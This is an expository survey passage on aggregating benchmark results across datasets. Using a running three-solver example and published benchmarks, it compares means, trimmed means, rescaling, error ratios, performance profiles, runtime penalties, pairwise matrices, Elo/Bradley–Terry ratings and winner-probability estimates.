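Stanford's HELM Capabilities went back to averaging scores in 2025, even though its tasks use different metrics. Choosing the mean is easier when all tasks share a metric, as in *HAKARI-Bench* (2026), which scores every retrieval task by the quality of the top ten search results. The paper gives the plain average over tasks as the leaderboard's default, although the leaderboard has also used a Borda score as its default.

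The median reverses the order to A, B, C. It resists outliers but ignores a lot of information. A would keep its median of 80 even if it had scored zero on datasets 5, 6 and 7.

A *trimmed mean* is a compromise between the mean and the median. It drops equal numbers of the highest and lowest scores and averages the rest. In the running example, the order of the solvers reverses as we trim more.

| Scores dropped from each end | A | B | C |
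|---|---|---|---|
| None (mean) | 76.6 | 78.0 | 80.0 |
| One | 79.2 | 79.2 | 78.4 |
| Two | 79.3 | 79.0 | 78.3 |
| Three (median) | 80 | 79 | 78 |

Any trimming removes C's score of 90, which is right if that score was a fluke but wrong if users will often meet datasets like dataset 7.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommends trimming for reinforcement learning, in which programs learn tasks such as video games by trial and error. Researchers usually rescale each game's score so that random play gets 0 and an average human gets 1, then average over the games. On a benchmark of 55 Atari games, two algorithms had rescaled scores above 50 on James Bond. That game alone adds at least 0.9 to each algorithm's mean, nearly as much as the mean of 1 that human-level play on all 55 games would give.

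The *interquartile mean* of Agarwal and colleagues pools the scores from every training run on every game, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the middle half. To test it, they trained five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 games and drew small samples from the results, since most papers on this benchmark report only three or five runs. The median's confidence interval was wide even at 50 runs. They also compared an algorithm with a copy of itself whose scores they had artificially raised. The median needed 25 runs to detect a 25% increase reliably and 100 runs to detect a 10% increase, while the interquartile mean needed far fewer. On the 55 games, however, the order of the algorithms still depended on which of the two summaries they used.

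They also propose the *optimality gap*, the average amount by which a solver falls short of a target, with no credit for exceeding it. With a target of 80% accuracy, the gap is 1.4 points for C, 2.0 for B and 3.4 for A. C's 90 counts as 80, but A's 60 counts as a 20-point shortfall, so the measure suits someone who mainly wants to avoid bad failures.

### Intervals around an average

Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting every average with a bootstrap confidence interval. They resample each game's training runs separately and keep all the games, so the interval shows how much the average might change if researchers trained the same algorithms again on the same games. The intervals worked well with ten runs per game but were too narrow with three.

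*fev-bench* instead resamples the forecasting tasks 1,000 times, which shows how much the result depends on the choice of tasks. Chronos-2 was clearly ahead of all the other models. TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 came next, but the results did not separate them.

The running example has one score per solver and dataset, so we can resample only the datasets. C's mean is 2.0 points higher than B's, but 34% of the possible resamples leave out dataset 7, and in those B leads by one point. The 95% interval for C's lead runs from −1 to +8 points.

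### Rescaling each dataset

If the datasets use different metrics, researchers can first put the scores on a common scale. *Min-max rescaling* gives the worst solver on each dataset 0 and the best 1, with the others in proportion:

$$z_{ij}=\frac{s_{ij}-\min_l s_{lj}}{\max_l s_{lj}-\min_l s_{lj}}$$

Averaged over the seven datasets, the rescaled scores are 0.62 for B, 0.57 for A and 0.29 for C. C comes last because rescaling gives every dataset the same range, however small the original gaps were. A's one-point lead over B on dataset 1 becomes 0.5, and C's 20-point lead over B on dataset 7 becomes only 0.67.

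The averages again depend on which solvers are in the pool. Without C, A has 0.57 and B has 0.43, so A moves ahead. With only two solvers, the winner of each dataset gets 1 and the loser gets 0, so the average is the share of datasets won. A very weak solver can also distort the scale. If a fourth solver crashed on dataset 1 and scored 0, the gap between A and C there would shrink from 1 to 0.025.

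Pinchuk adopted this rescaling in 2026 for a benchmark of four data-science competitions with different metrics, replacing an older score based on ranks. The rank-based results appear only in an appendix. The new score keeps the relative sizes of the gaps between models within a competition but, as Pinchuk notes, it depends on the range of the models tested. In one competition the best model's median score was 0.928 and a weak model's was 0.813. If those two set the range, a model with 0.920 gets a rescaled score of 0.93. If the weak model were left out and the lowest score were 0.915, the same model would get 0.38.

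A similar method uses *z-scores*. On each dataset, we subtract the mean of all the solvers' scores from each solver's score and divide by the standard deviation. *ScoringBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict from tabular data, ranks models by average rank in the main text. Its live leaderboard uses average z-score instead, because ranks discard the size of differences. The two sets of rankings had a correlation of about 0.97.

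In the running example, the average z-scores put the solvers in the order B, A, C, the same as average rank. This agreement is weaker support for ranks than it seems, because z-scores also discard much of the information about how large the gaps between solvers are. C's z-score for its 20-point win on dataset 7 is 1.34, and A's for a one-point win on dataset 1 is 1.22.

### Fixed reference points

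Rescaling doesn't depend on the pool if the two ends of the scale are fixed. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developers of the Beam model describe rescaling each evaluation between a lower reference score $f_j$, from a model they aim to match or exceed, and an upper reference $h_j$, from a stronger model that is their current target:

$$z_{ij}=\frac{s_{ij}-f_j}{h_j-f_j}$$

They keep values below 0 and above 1, so a model gets full credit for exceeding the target.

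The average of these scores is a weighted mean in which one point on dataset *j* has weight $1/(h_j-f_j)$, so a dataset counts more when its two references are closer together. If the references in the running example are 75 and 80 on datasets 1 to 6, and 50 and 100 on dataset 7, a point on any of the first six datasets is worth ten times as much as a point on dataset 7. The averages are then 0.80 for B, 0.77 for A and 0.69 for C. If the references were 50 and 100 on every dataset, the order would be the same as for mean accuracy, with C first.

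The Beam developers replaced the upper reference with stronger models as their work progressed. Each replacement gives less weight to the evaluations on which the upper reference improved most, so it can change the order of two older models whose scores on the individual evaluations have not changed. Leaderboards that update their references need to recalculate every model's overall score each time.

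A poor choice of reference can bring back the outlier problem. Researchers often divide scores on Procgen, a set of 16 games, by those of PPO, a standard algorithm. Agarwal and colleagues found that this gives a few games a very large effect on the mean, and they recommend using each game's estimated minimum and maximum scores instead.

### Ratios to a baseline

Another exchange rate treats equal percentage changes in error as equally important, so halving the error counts the same on every dataset. Let $e_{ij}$ be the error of solver *i* on dataset *j*, and let $\beta$ be a baseline solver. The geometric mean of the error ratios is

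$$G_i=\left(\prod_{j=1}^{n}\frac{e_{ij}}{e_{\beta j}}\right)^{1/n}.$$

In the running example, the error is 100 minus the accuracy. With A as the baseline, $G$ is 1 for A, 0.96 for B and 0.85 for C, so C's error is typically about 15% lower than A's.

The choice of baseline does not affect the order, because we can split the formula into two parts:

$$G_i=\frac{\left(\prod_j e_{ij}\right)^{1/n}}{\left(\prod_j e_{\beta j}\right)^{1/n}}$$

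The denominator is the same for every solver, so changing the baseline doesn't change their order. With B as the baseline, the values are 1.04 for A, 1 for B and 0.89 for C, which is the same order as before. *fev-bench* credits this property to a 1986 paper by Fleming and Wallace. Because the denominator is shared, adding a solver to the pool also can't change the order of two others.

With the ordinary mean of ratios, the choice of baseline can change which solver looks better. Suppose X has errors of 10 and 20 on two datasets, and Y has errors of 20 and 10. With X as the baseline, Y's ratios are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25, so Y seems 25% worse. With Y as the baseline, X seems 25% worse. The geometric mean of the ratios is 1 in both cases.

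Some recent benchmarks still use the ordinary mean. In *1GC-7RC*, Kampa, Deuser and colleagues (2026) had AI coding agents train models for seven machine learning tasks and averaged each agent's percentage improvement over a baseline. The baseline accuracy was 34.3% on image classification and 80.6% on a tabular task, so the largest possible improvements are 192% and 24%. An agent that raised image accuracy by ten points would gain 29%, more than a perfect score on the tabular task would earn. *Prompt2Skill* (2026) averages percentage changes over 19 combinations of model and benchmark and reports a gain of 36.1% over its direct baseline. The paper warns that a combination with a small baseline score can contribute a large change. An increase from 2% to 4% correct counts as much as one from 40% to 80%.

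A ratio of errors can also lead to a different conclusion from a ratio of accuracies. Suppose one solver has accuracies of 50% and 99% on two datasets, and another has 60% and 98%. The second solver's geometric mean accuracy is 9% higher, but its geometric mean error is also 26% higher, because its error on the second dataset is twice the first solver's (2% versus 1%).

### Where win rates and ratios disagree

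The skill score in *fev-bench* is $1-G$, with a baseline that repeats the values from the previous season. Its results show that a cardinal summary can add information to a win rate, because the skill score and the win rate rank three models in exactly opposite orders for the accuracy of the full range of predicted outcomes.

| Model | Average win rate | Skill score |
|---|---|---|
| FlowState | 73.3% | 39.9% |
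| Toto-1.0 | 72.4% | 40.8% |
| TabPFN-TS | 69.7% | 41.5% |

A likely reason is that TabPFN-TS can use information about the future, such as planned sales promotions, which the other two do not use. On the 42 tasks that include such changing information, using it raised TabPFN-TS's skill score from 34.1% to 42.5%. Large gains on some tasks would raise its average reduction in error more than its number of wins. The gaps between these three models are small, and their order might change on another set of tasks.

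### Errors near zero

The geometric mean is sensitive to errors close to zero. If C's error on dataset 7 were 0.1% instead of 10%, C's mean accuracy would rise by only 1.4 points, but its geometric mean ratio to A would fall from 0.85 to 0.44. If C's error there were zero, the ratio would be zero, the best possible, regardless of C's results on the other six datasets. If the baseline's error is zero, the ratio is undefined.

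*fev-bench* limits this effect by replacing any ratio below 0.01 with 0.01 and any ratio above 100 with 100. With this limit, an error of zero for C on dataset 7 would give an average ratio of 0.54. However, the order of the solvers can then depend on the baseline, because a different baseline may push different ratios past the limits.

They also need a rule for models that crash or run out of time, so they give such a model the baseline's error on that task, for a ratio of 1. This mildly penalizes a strong model but rewards one that would have done worse than the baseline.

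Errors can also be infinite. Log loss, a common measure for predicted probabilities, is infinite if a model gives zero probability to something that then happens, and one infinite value makes the mean infinite. Berta and colleagues therefore prefer the Brier score, which has an upper limit, and report the average improvement in it as well as win rates.

### Ratios to the best solver

Researchers can also divide each result by the best result on the same dataset instead of by a fixed baseline's result. The geometric mean still puts the solvers in the same order, because all their results on a dataset are divided by the same number. In the running example, the average ratios to the lowest error are 1.25 for A, 1.20 for B and 1.07 for C.

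The ordinary mean of such ratios does depend on which solvers are compared. Zhang and colleagues compared their four language-model harnesses by dividing each one's score by the best harness's score on the same benchmark. They averaged these ratios over benchmarks with the ordinary mean, then over models with the geometric mean. If a new harness beat the best score on one benchmark, that benchmark would count for less in the mean, which could reverse the order of two other harnesses. The paper also reports win rates, so readers can see whether the two measures agree.

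### Performance profiles

All the summaries above give one number per solver. Dolan and Moré, in *Benchmarking Optimization Software with Performance Profiles*, introduced a curve instead. For each factor $\tau$ of 1 or more, the *performance profile* of a solver is the share of datasets on which its error, running time or other cost is at most $\tau$ times the lowest in the pool:

$$\rho_i(\tau)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left\{e_{ij}\le\tau\,\min_l e_{lj}\right\}$$

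The table shows the number of datasets, out of seven, on which each solver's error in the running example is within a given factor of the lowest.

| Factor | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 1.05 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| 1.1 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The first row gives the first-place counts, where A leads. B leads if errors up to 5% above the lowest are acceptable, and C leads if the limit is 10%. Each solver therefore leads at some factor, and the reader chooses which factor to use. Outliers have a limited effect on the profile, because changing the results on one dataset can move a curve by at most $1/n$ at any factor.

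Dolan and Moré compared the running times of four optimization programs on 44 problems. LOQO was the fastest on 61% of them. MINOS solved three quarters of the problems within a smaller multiple of the fastest time than the others did. SNOPT had fewer wins than either, but it eventually solved over 90% of the problems. On a larger set with more kinds of problem, LOQO solved the largest share within every multiple of the fastest time, which made it a clear winner there but not on the smaller set.

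### Profiles with more than two solvers

A profile compares each solver with the best in the pool, so it can mislead readers who use it to compare two solvers that are not the best. Gould and Scott (2016), in *A Note on Performance Profiles for Benchmarking Software*, illustrate this with invented running times for three solvers, P, Q and R.

| Solver | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Problem 4 | Problem 5 |
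|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Q | 1.5 | 1.2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| R | 1 | 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 |

Removing P from the profile reverses the order of Q and R at a factor of 2. With P included, P is within a factor of 2 of the fastest time on all five problems, R on three and Q on two, so R seems to be the second-best choice. Without P, Q is within a factor of 2 on all five problems and R still on only three. Q is four times as fast as R on problems 4 and 5, but the first profile doesn't show this at a factor of 2 because P is so much faster than both.

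Gould and Scott found the same effect in real results for three solvers on 207 problems. The solver ma97 was the fastest on 59% of the problems. The curve for mi35 lay below the other two for all factors up to 5, which suggested it was the worst. After they removed ma97, mi35 did better than diag, the remaining solver, for all factors up to 10. Gould and Scott recommend repeatedly removing the best solver and redrawing the profile until only two solvers are left.

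The order changes because the reader compares the curves at one factor or over a limited range. If the factor is plotted on a logarithmic axis, the area between a solver's curve and the line at 100% is the average logarithm of its ratio to the best. Ordering solvers by this area gives the same order as the geometric mean, so adding a third solver cannot change the order of the other two. This holds only if every solver finishes every problem.

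Curves based on fixed thresholds avoid the problem too. Agarwal and colleagues plot the share of training runs that score above each level on a scale set by random and human play, so an algorithm's curve depends only on its own runs. These curves often cross. On the Atari games, the algorithm IQN seems better than Rainbow at levels above twice human performance and worse below it.

Fasano, Piermarini and Roma (2026), in *Benchmarking Optimization Algorithms with Quality Profiles and Test Set Profiles*, add that researchers who compare running times usually leave out problems on which the solvers reach different answers, because those times are not comparable. Their *quality profile* instead shows the share of problems on which a solver gets within a given fraction of the distance from the starting point to a reference answer. The reference is the best answer that any solver in the pool found,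 so adding a solver can change every curve.

### Solvers that run out of time

If a solver reaches the time limit, we know only that it needs longer than the limit. Leaving out every problem that some solver failed to finish, as Dolan and Moré point out, biases the average against the most reliable solvers. *Penalized average runtime* instead counts each unsolved problem as a multiple *c* of the time limit *T*. If a solver leaves *u* problems unsolved and takes time $t_j$ on each of the others, the measure is

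$$\text{PAR}_c=\frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_{j\ \text{solved}}t_j+c\,T\,u\right).$$

Contests often use a multiple of 2, as the pseudo-Boolean competition does, or 10. Researchers write these measures as PAR2 and PAR10.

Suppose there are ten problems with a time limit of 1,000 seconds each. Solver X solves nine in 300 seconds each and times out on the tenth, while solver Y solves all ten in 500 seconds each.

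| Treatment of the unsolved problem | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Left out for both solvers | 300 | 500 |
| Counted as twice the limit (PAR2) | 470 | 500 |
| Counted as ten times the limit (PAR10) | 1,270 | 500 |

X has the better average when the multiple is below 2.3, and Y does when it is above 2.3. Dolan and Moré object that the choice of penalty is subjective. The right multiple depends on how much an unsolved problem matters to the user, which the results can't show.

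A performance profile needs no penalty for failed runs, because one never counts as within any factor of the best time. The curve levels off at the share of problems that the solver finished. *Best practices for comparing optimization algorithms* (2017) describes this combination of speed and success rate as the main advantage of profiles.

### The Multiple Comparison Matrix

Each cell of the Multiple Comparison Matrix, a grid of pairwise results that Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues proposed, contains the mean difference in score between the row's solver and the column's, the numbers of wins, ties and losses, and the p-value from a Wilcoxon test. The color of the cell shows the mean difference, and bold type marks p-values below 0.05.

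One cell compares ROCKET with H-InceptionTime, two of the time series classifiers tested on 108 datasets. ROCKET's accuracy was 0.0008 (0.08 percentage points) higher on average. It was more accurate on 51 datasets, equally accurate on 8 and less accurate on 49. The p-value is 0.7452. Together, these three entries show almost no difference between the two classifiers.

Adding or removing other solvers doesn't change this cell, because its entries use only these two solvers' scores and its p-value is not corrected for multiple comparisons. The matrix orders solvers by mean score, so the relative order of any two doesn't depend on the others either.

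The matrix for the running example shows a conflict that any single summary would hide.

| Pair | Mean difference (points) | Wins, ties, losses | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| C against B | +2.0 | 1, 0, 6 | 0.36 |
| C against A | +3.4 | 3, 0, 4 | 0.47 |
| B against A | +1.4 | 3, 0, 4 | 0.48 |

In every pair, the solver with the higher mean won fewer datasets, and none of the p-values is close to significant.

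The bold type can draw attention to the wrong cells. H-InceptionTime's mean gain of 0.33 points over InceptionTime is in bold because its p-value is just below 0.05, but ROCKET's larger mean gain of 0.41 points is not.

The matrix also grows quickly. The 24 classifiers available to Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues form 276 pairs. For papers that propose a new method, they suggest a smaller matrix with only the new methods as rows.

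The mean differences and the order of the solvers are meaningful only if scores are comparable across datasets. This holds for the 108 datasets, which all use accuracy, but not for a benchmark that mixes accuracy with other metrics. The Wilcoxon test also requires comparable scores, so with mixed metrics only the wins, ties and losses keep their meaning. If every metric is an error, researchers can replace the mean difference with the geometric mean of the two solvers' error ratios. *fev-bench* reports this mean and the win rate for each pair of models, with bootstrap intervals for both.

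## Strength ratings and the chance of winning the next dataset

One hundred solvers form 4,950 pairs. Several recent benchmarks condense the pairwise results into one rating per solver, on the scale used for chess players. The gap between two ratings gives an estimated chance that one solver beats the other on a dataset.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The *Bradley–Terry model* gives every solver a positive number called its strength. If A has strength $a$ and B has strength $b$, the chance that A beats B on a dataset is

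$$\frac{a}{a+b}.$$

A solver with strength 2 therefore has a two-in-three chance of beating a solver with strength 1. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model in 1952. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had introduced it earlier, according to *Estimation of partial rankings from sparse, noisy comparisons* (2025). *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) applies it to learning algorithms tested on many datasets.

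Researchers usually fit the strengths by *maximum likelihood*, which means choosing the values that make the observed wins and losses as probable as possible. Let $P_i$ be solver *i*'s pairwise wins and $n_{il}$ the number of datasets on which it met solver *l*. The best-fitting strengths satisfy

$$P_i=\sum_{l\neq i}n_{il}\,\frac{a_i}{a_i+a_l}$$

for every solver, so each solver's actual number of wins equals the number that the model expects. A computer can start with every strength at 1, replace each $a_i$ by $P_i\big/\sum_{l\neq i}\frac{n_{il}}{a_i+a_l}$, and repeat until the values stop changing.

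In the running example, A has 8 wins, B has 9 and C has 4. With A's strength set to 1, B's fitted strength is 1.23 and C's is 0.44.

| Pair | Actual result | Fitted chance for the first solver | Expected wins in 7 meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 4–3 | 45% | 3.1 |
| A against C | 4–3 | 69% | 4.9 |
| B against C | 6–1 | 74% | 5.1 |

The expected wins for A add up to 8, as they must, but the predictions for individual pairs don't match the results. The model gives A a 45% chance of beating B, although A won four of their seven comparisons.

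An *Elo rating* is the same strength on a logarithmic scale, $400\log_{10}a_i$ plus a constant. The chance that A beats B is then

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}},$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the ratings. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, or a 91% chance, and a lead of 100 points means a 64% chance. B is 35 points above A, and A is 142 points above C.

### Why Elo gives the same order as average rank

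If every pair of solvers meets on all *n* datasets, we can divide the fitting equation by *n* and add the term for $l=i$, which is always 1/2, to both sides:

$$\frac{P_i}{n}+\frac12=\sum_{l=1}^{k}\frac{a_i}{a_i+a_l}$$

The right-hand side is the same increasing function of $a_i$ for every solver, so a solver with more wins has a higher strength. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* describes it as a familiar result that the model ranks teams by their won-lost records when all teams play each other equally often. Total wins and average rank give the same order, so Elo ratings computed from a complete table also order the solvers by average rank.

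Elo ratings therefore ignore the size of each win and depend on the pool, as average rank does. Without C, the model reproduces A's four wins in seven against B, which puts A 50 points ahead. Adding C puts B 35 points ahead, because B beat C six times and A beat C only four times. Fixing one solver's rating as a reference doesn't remove this dependence on the pool. With A fixed at 1000, B goes from 950 to 1035 when C joins.

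The model also assumes that odds multiply along a chain. If A's odds against B are 2 to 1 and B's odds against C are 3 to 1, then A's odds against C must be 6 to 1. In the running example, the results give A odds of 4 to 3 against B and B odds of 6 to 1 against C. These imply odds of 8 to 1 for A against C, but A won only four of its seven meetings with C. For the cycle of X, Y and Z, the model gives all three solvers the same rating, and so an even chance in every meeting.

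The standard model does not allow draws. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) uses an extension in which the chances of a win, a loss and a draw are proportional to $a$, $b$ and $\nu\sqrt{ab}$, where $\nu$ measures how common draws are. The maximum-likelihood fit then makes each solver's expected wins plus half its expected draws equal the observed total, so in a complete table it still orders solvers by average rank, with tied solvers sharing ranks.

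### Elo ratings in recent benchmarks

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) rated 16 models for tabular data on 51 datasets, selected by hand from 1,053. It followed the method of Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between the answers of two chatbots. The rating of a random forest with default settings is fixed at 1000. The benchmark uses different metrics for two-class, multiclass and regression tasks, and with ratings, its maintainers don't have to average them.

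Some models can't run on every dataset. TabPFNv2, for example, accepts at most 10,000 training examples, so it can run on only 33 of the 51 datasets. The paper rates such models separately on the datasets they can handle, while the live leaderboard fills in the missing results. Every model on the leaderboard then has a result for every dataset, so the Elo order should closely match the average-rank order.

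Erickson and colleagues warn against concluding from a single ranking that the lower-ranked models are unnecessary. When they combined all the models' predictions, the combination did better than any single model, and the highest-rated models did not always have the largest weights in it.

By November 2026 the leaderboard had 109 entries covering 59 models, according to *Seldon TFM family* (2026), which introduces three new models. Seldon had a rating of 1904, 94 points below the leader, LimiX-2-1016. That gap gives Seldon a 37% chance of beating LimiX on a dataset. For classification tasks alone, Seldon was third, behind LimiX and Kumo-Tabular. Seldon's developers also run their own leaderboard, with 116 entries and one metric for every classification dataset. There Seldon is second with a rating of 1947, ahead of Kumo-Tabular at 1941. That six-point lead gives Seldon a 51% chance of beating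 Kumo-Tabular on a dataset, and the 95% interval for Seldon's rating runs from 89 points below it to 126 above, so the change in their order is weak evidence that either model is better.

Seldon's rating rises to 2433 on the ten medium-sized classification datasets. If the reference model is also rated 1000 there, the ratings imply odds of about 3,800 to one in Seldon's favor. Ten datasets are too few to measure such odds directly. The rating method calculates them by multiplying the odds along a chain of intermediate models, so they are only as reliable as the assumption that odds multiply in this way.

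In an appendix to *CalArena*, Berta and colleagues report Elo ratings for calibration methods, treating each experiment as a set of matches between all the methods. They prefer win rates for the main results because win rates are easier to interpret. The two measures must rank methods in the same order within one complete group of experiments, but their averages over several groups can give different orders. Suppose X beats a common rival on 50% of the datasets in one group and 95% in another, while Y beats it on 75% in both. Y has the higher average win rate (75% against 72.5%), but X has the higher average Elo lead over the rival (256 points against 191) because the Elo scale stretches differences between win rates close to 100%.

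*TASKBRIDGE* (Choi, Lee and Yoo, 2026) also uses Elo ratings in its opening chart to compare methods for finding unusual rows in tables.

### Elo with unequal weights

Hudson (2026), in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, computes ratings in a different way. Hudson, who works at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, collected published scores for 288 language models on 452 benchmarks and assigned the benchmarks to categories of work, such as processing information. In each category, the models start at 1500 and meet on every benchmark that both have taken. After each comparison, a model's rating changes by

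$$\Delta R_i=32\,w_b\,(S_i-E_i),$$

where $S_i$ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, $E_i$ is the chance of winning implied by the current ratings, and $w_b$ is the weight of the benchmark. The computer goes through all the comparisons 20 times. If the ratings have settled by then, the changes for each model add up to roughly zero, which is the maximum-likelihood condition with weighted comparisons.

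The weight is the product of three numbers between 0 and 1, which measure how widely the ten best recent models are spread on the benchmark, what share of recent models have taken it, and how new those models are. A benchmark with values of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3 has a weight of 0.054, so a win over an equally rated model adds 0.9 points instead of 16. Widely used benchmarks have influence beyond their weight, since each model gets 99 comparisons on a benchmark with 100 models but only nine on a benchmark with ten.

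Hudson compared four weighting schemes, including equal weights. The rankings correlated above 0.90 with each other, and in one business area the top three models hardly moved when parts of the formula were left out.

As a last step, Hudson rescales the ratings in each category to a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. This makes categories easier to compare, but a reader can no longer convert a gap between two ratings into a chance of winning. The scores also change when new models enter.

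### What ratings add

Ratings are most useful when some solvers have no results on some datasets. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) presents the model as a natural way to extend win counts to tournaments where competitors play different numbers of matches against opponents of different strength.

Suppose another paper tests a solver D against C alone, on 12 other datasets, and D wins on eight. D's normalized winning number is 67%, higher than B's 64%. But the Bradley–Terry model accounts for C being a weak rival. D's odds against C are 2 to 1, which puts it 120 points above C, while B is 177 above C. D is therefore 57 points below B and 22 below A.

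This correction works for weak rivals, but it doesn't help when a solver skips the datasets that suit it least. If A had no results on datasets 5 and 6, where it came last, it would be 149 points above B instead of 35 below. If A also skipped dataset 7, it would have won all its comparisons. No finite strength fits such a record best, because a higher strength always makes the record more probable. Software has to cap the rating or pull it toward the others, and the size of A's lead depends on how it does this.

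A second advantage is that the ratings give a fitted chance of winning for each pair of solvers. In a complete table, the average of a solver's fitted chances against its rivals equals its mean win rate, so the added information is in the estimates for individual pairs. When two solvers have met only a few times, such an estimate can be more stable than their direct results, provided that the model's assumption about chains is roughly right. If they have met often, their direct record gives an estimate without that assumption.

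Benchmarks also publish intervals for ratings, although researchers can compute intervals for win rates in the same way. TabArena uses 100 bootstrap rounds, so only two or three rounds lie beyond each end of a 95% interval. In the running example, B's 35-point lead is very uncertain, because B has more wins than A in 56% of all possible resamples of the seven datasets, A has more in 37%, and they tie in 7%.

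### Which solver is likeliest to win a new dataset?

Ratings estimate the chance that one solver beats another. To pick the solver most likely to be best on a new dataset, we need the chance that each solver beats all the others at once. The *Plackett–Luce model* extends Bradley–Terry to give this. A solver's chance of coming first is its strength divided by the sum of all the strengths. The same rule then gives each remaining solver's chance of coming second, and so on.

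Painsky estimates these chances more directly in *Who is the Winning Algorithm?* If the datasets are independent draws from the same source, the maximum-likelihood estimate of a solver's chance of winning the next one is its first-place share. Painsky argues that lower places carry information too, since a solver that often comes second is more likely to win in future than one that never comes close. The simplest of the proposed estimates uses the first two places:

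$$\hat p_i=\frac{w\,F_i+(1-w)\,G_i}{n},\qquad w=1-\frac{1}{2n+2}$$

Here $F_i$ and $G_i$ are the numbers of datasets on which the solver came first and second. With seven datasets, *w* is 15/16, so a second place counts for one fifteenth of a first place.

This weight minimizes an upper bound on the total error in the worst case, where one solver always comes second. With three solvers and seven datasets, the bound falls only from 0.65 to 0.63. Painsky considers the worst case very unlikely in practice and offers a second method that chooses the weights from the data. It leaves out each dataset in turn, estimates each solver's chance of winning from the rest of the datasets, and picks the weights that give the highest probabilities to the actual winners. Painsky usually limits it to the first three places and doesn't let a lower place count for more than a higher one.

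The table applies these methods to the running example.

| Estimate of the chance of winning the next dataset | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-place share | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| First two places, fixed weights | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| First three places, weights from the data | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Plackett–Luce model | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.18 |

The third method gives every place the same weight, so the three solvers have equal chances of winning the next dataset. Seven datasets are too few for the method to detect any relationship between past places and the next winner.

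The Plackett–Luce model gives B the highest chance of winning the next dataset, although A came first twice as often as B. The model can't represent a solver like A, which comes either first or last. Under the model, a solver's chance of coming first is always lower than its chance of beating any single rival. For A, both observed shares are 4/7, because A beats B on exactly the datasets where it beats C.

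Painsky objects that the Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce models assume a very specific structure. Even solvers with independent, normally distributed scores and different means do not fit them. When all the scores have the same spread, the mismatch is small for pairs. If X beats Y 84.1% of the time and Y beats Z equally often, normal scores imply that X beats Z 97.7% of the time, and Bradley–Terry implies 96.6%. The mismatch is more serious for solvers whose results vary by very different amounts, such as A and B in the running example.

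Painsky tested the estimates on three published comparisons by fitting them to some of the datasets and predicting the winners on the rest. The score is the average negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual winner, so lower is better.

| Comparison | First-place share | Weights from the data | Borda count | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 algorithms on 36 hard tabular datasets | 1.86 | 1.78 | 1.91 | 1.97 |
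| 51 classifiers from the 179-classifier study | 3.34 | 3.32 | 3.46 | 3.51 |
| 20 models on 111 datasets | 2.45 | 2.42 | 2.59 | 2.72 |

The gains over the first-place share are small. In the first comparison, the typical probability given to the winner rises from about 15.6% to 16.9%. The p-values for the three gains are 0.0075, 0.07 and 0.01. The extra information still helps separate CatBoost and XGBoost, two programs that combine many decision trees. They had equal numbers of first places in the first comparison, but XGBoost came second 16 times and CatBoost five times. The new estimate of the chance of winning the next dataset is 28% for XGBoost and 24% for CatBoost.

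The figures for the other two methods are weaker evidence. A Borda count is by design a poor guide to the chance of winning, since a solver that always comes second earns many points. Painsky's results also contain orders that a complete table can't produce. For the 20 models, the average rank places AutoGluon, CatBoost and LightGBM highest, the Borda count places AutoGluon, ResNet and LightGBM highest, and Bradley–Terry places CatBoost first. Painsky fitted Bradley–Terry to only the top three places in the first comparison, and may have done something similar in the others.

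### A confidence set for the likeliest winner

An estimate doesn't tell us how sure we can be of the favorite. Painsky (2025), in *Near Optimal Inference for the Best-Performing Algorithm*, constructs a set of solvers that contains the one most likely to win the next dataset with 95% confidence. With many datasets, the set contains every solver whose first-place share is within

$$3.92\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

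of the highest share, $\hat p$. A second formula covers small samples.

In the running example, the margin of 0.73 is larger than A's share of 0.57, so no solver can be ruled out. If a larger benchmark had the same proportions, 21 datasets would be just enough to rule out C, and 49 would rule out B as well.

Painsky applied the small-sample version to the same three comparisons. For the 36 classifiers written in R from the 179-classifier study, the set contained only random forest (first on 25.6% of datasets) and AdaBoost (13.7%). Under the Nemenyi test, 28 of the 36 were not significantly worse than the best. For the 20 models, the set contained only AutoGluon, but under the Nemenyi test eight others were not significantly worse. The paper reports 57 datasets for that comparison, but the published shares fit 111. The large-sample formula leaves only AutoGluon in the set with either number.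 For the 36 hard datasets, the set contained every algorithm.

The Nemenyi test is used to find solvers with a worse average rank, while the confidence set concerns only first places, so the smaller sets don't show that the new method is better at the same task. Near-copies of a solver split first places between them, which is why Painsky kept only one version of each classifier.

### Models that use the scores

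Ratings and win probabilities leave out the size of the differences. A *mixed-effects model* keeps it by describing the scores themselves. In a simple version, the score of solver *i* on dataset *j* in run *t* is

$$s_{ijt}=\mu+\alpha_i+b_j+\varepsilon_{ijt},$$

where $\mu$ is an overall average, $\alpha_i$ is how much better or worse the solver is, $b_j$ is how easy the dataset is, and $\varepsilon_{ijt}$ is noise. The model treats the $b_j$ as random draws from a normal distribution, because the datasets stand for a larger population. Researchers can add effects for the seed, for the training budget, or for a solver that does unusually well on some datasets. A Bayesian hierarchical model has the same layers and puts a probability distribution on every unknown, so its results are probabilities rather than p-values. The hierarchical model that Benavoli and colleagues prefer to their signed-rank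 test is of this kind.

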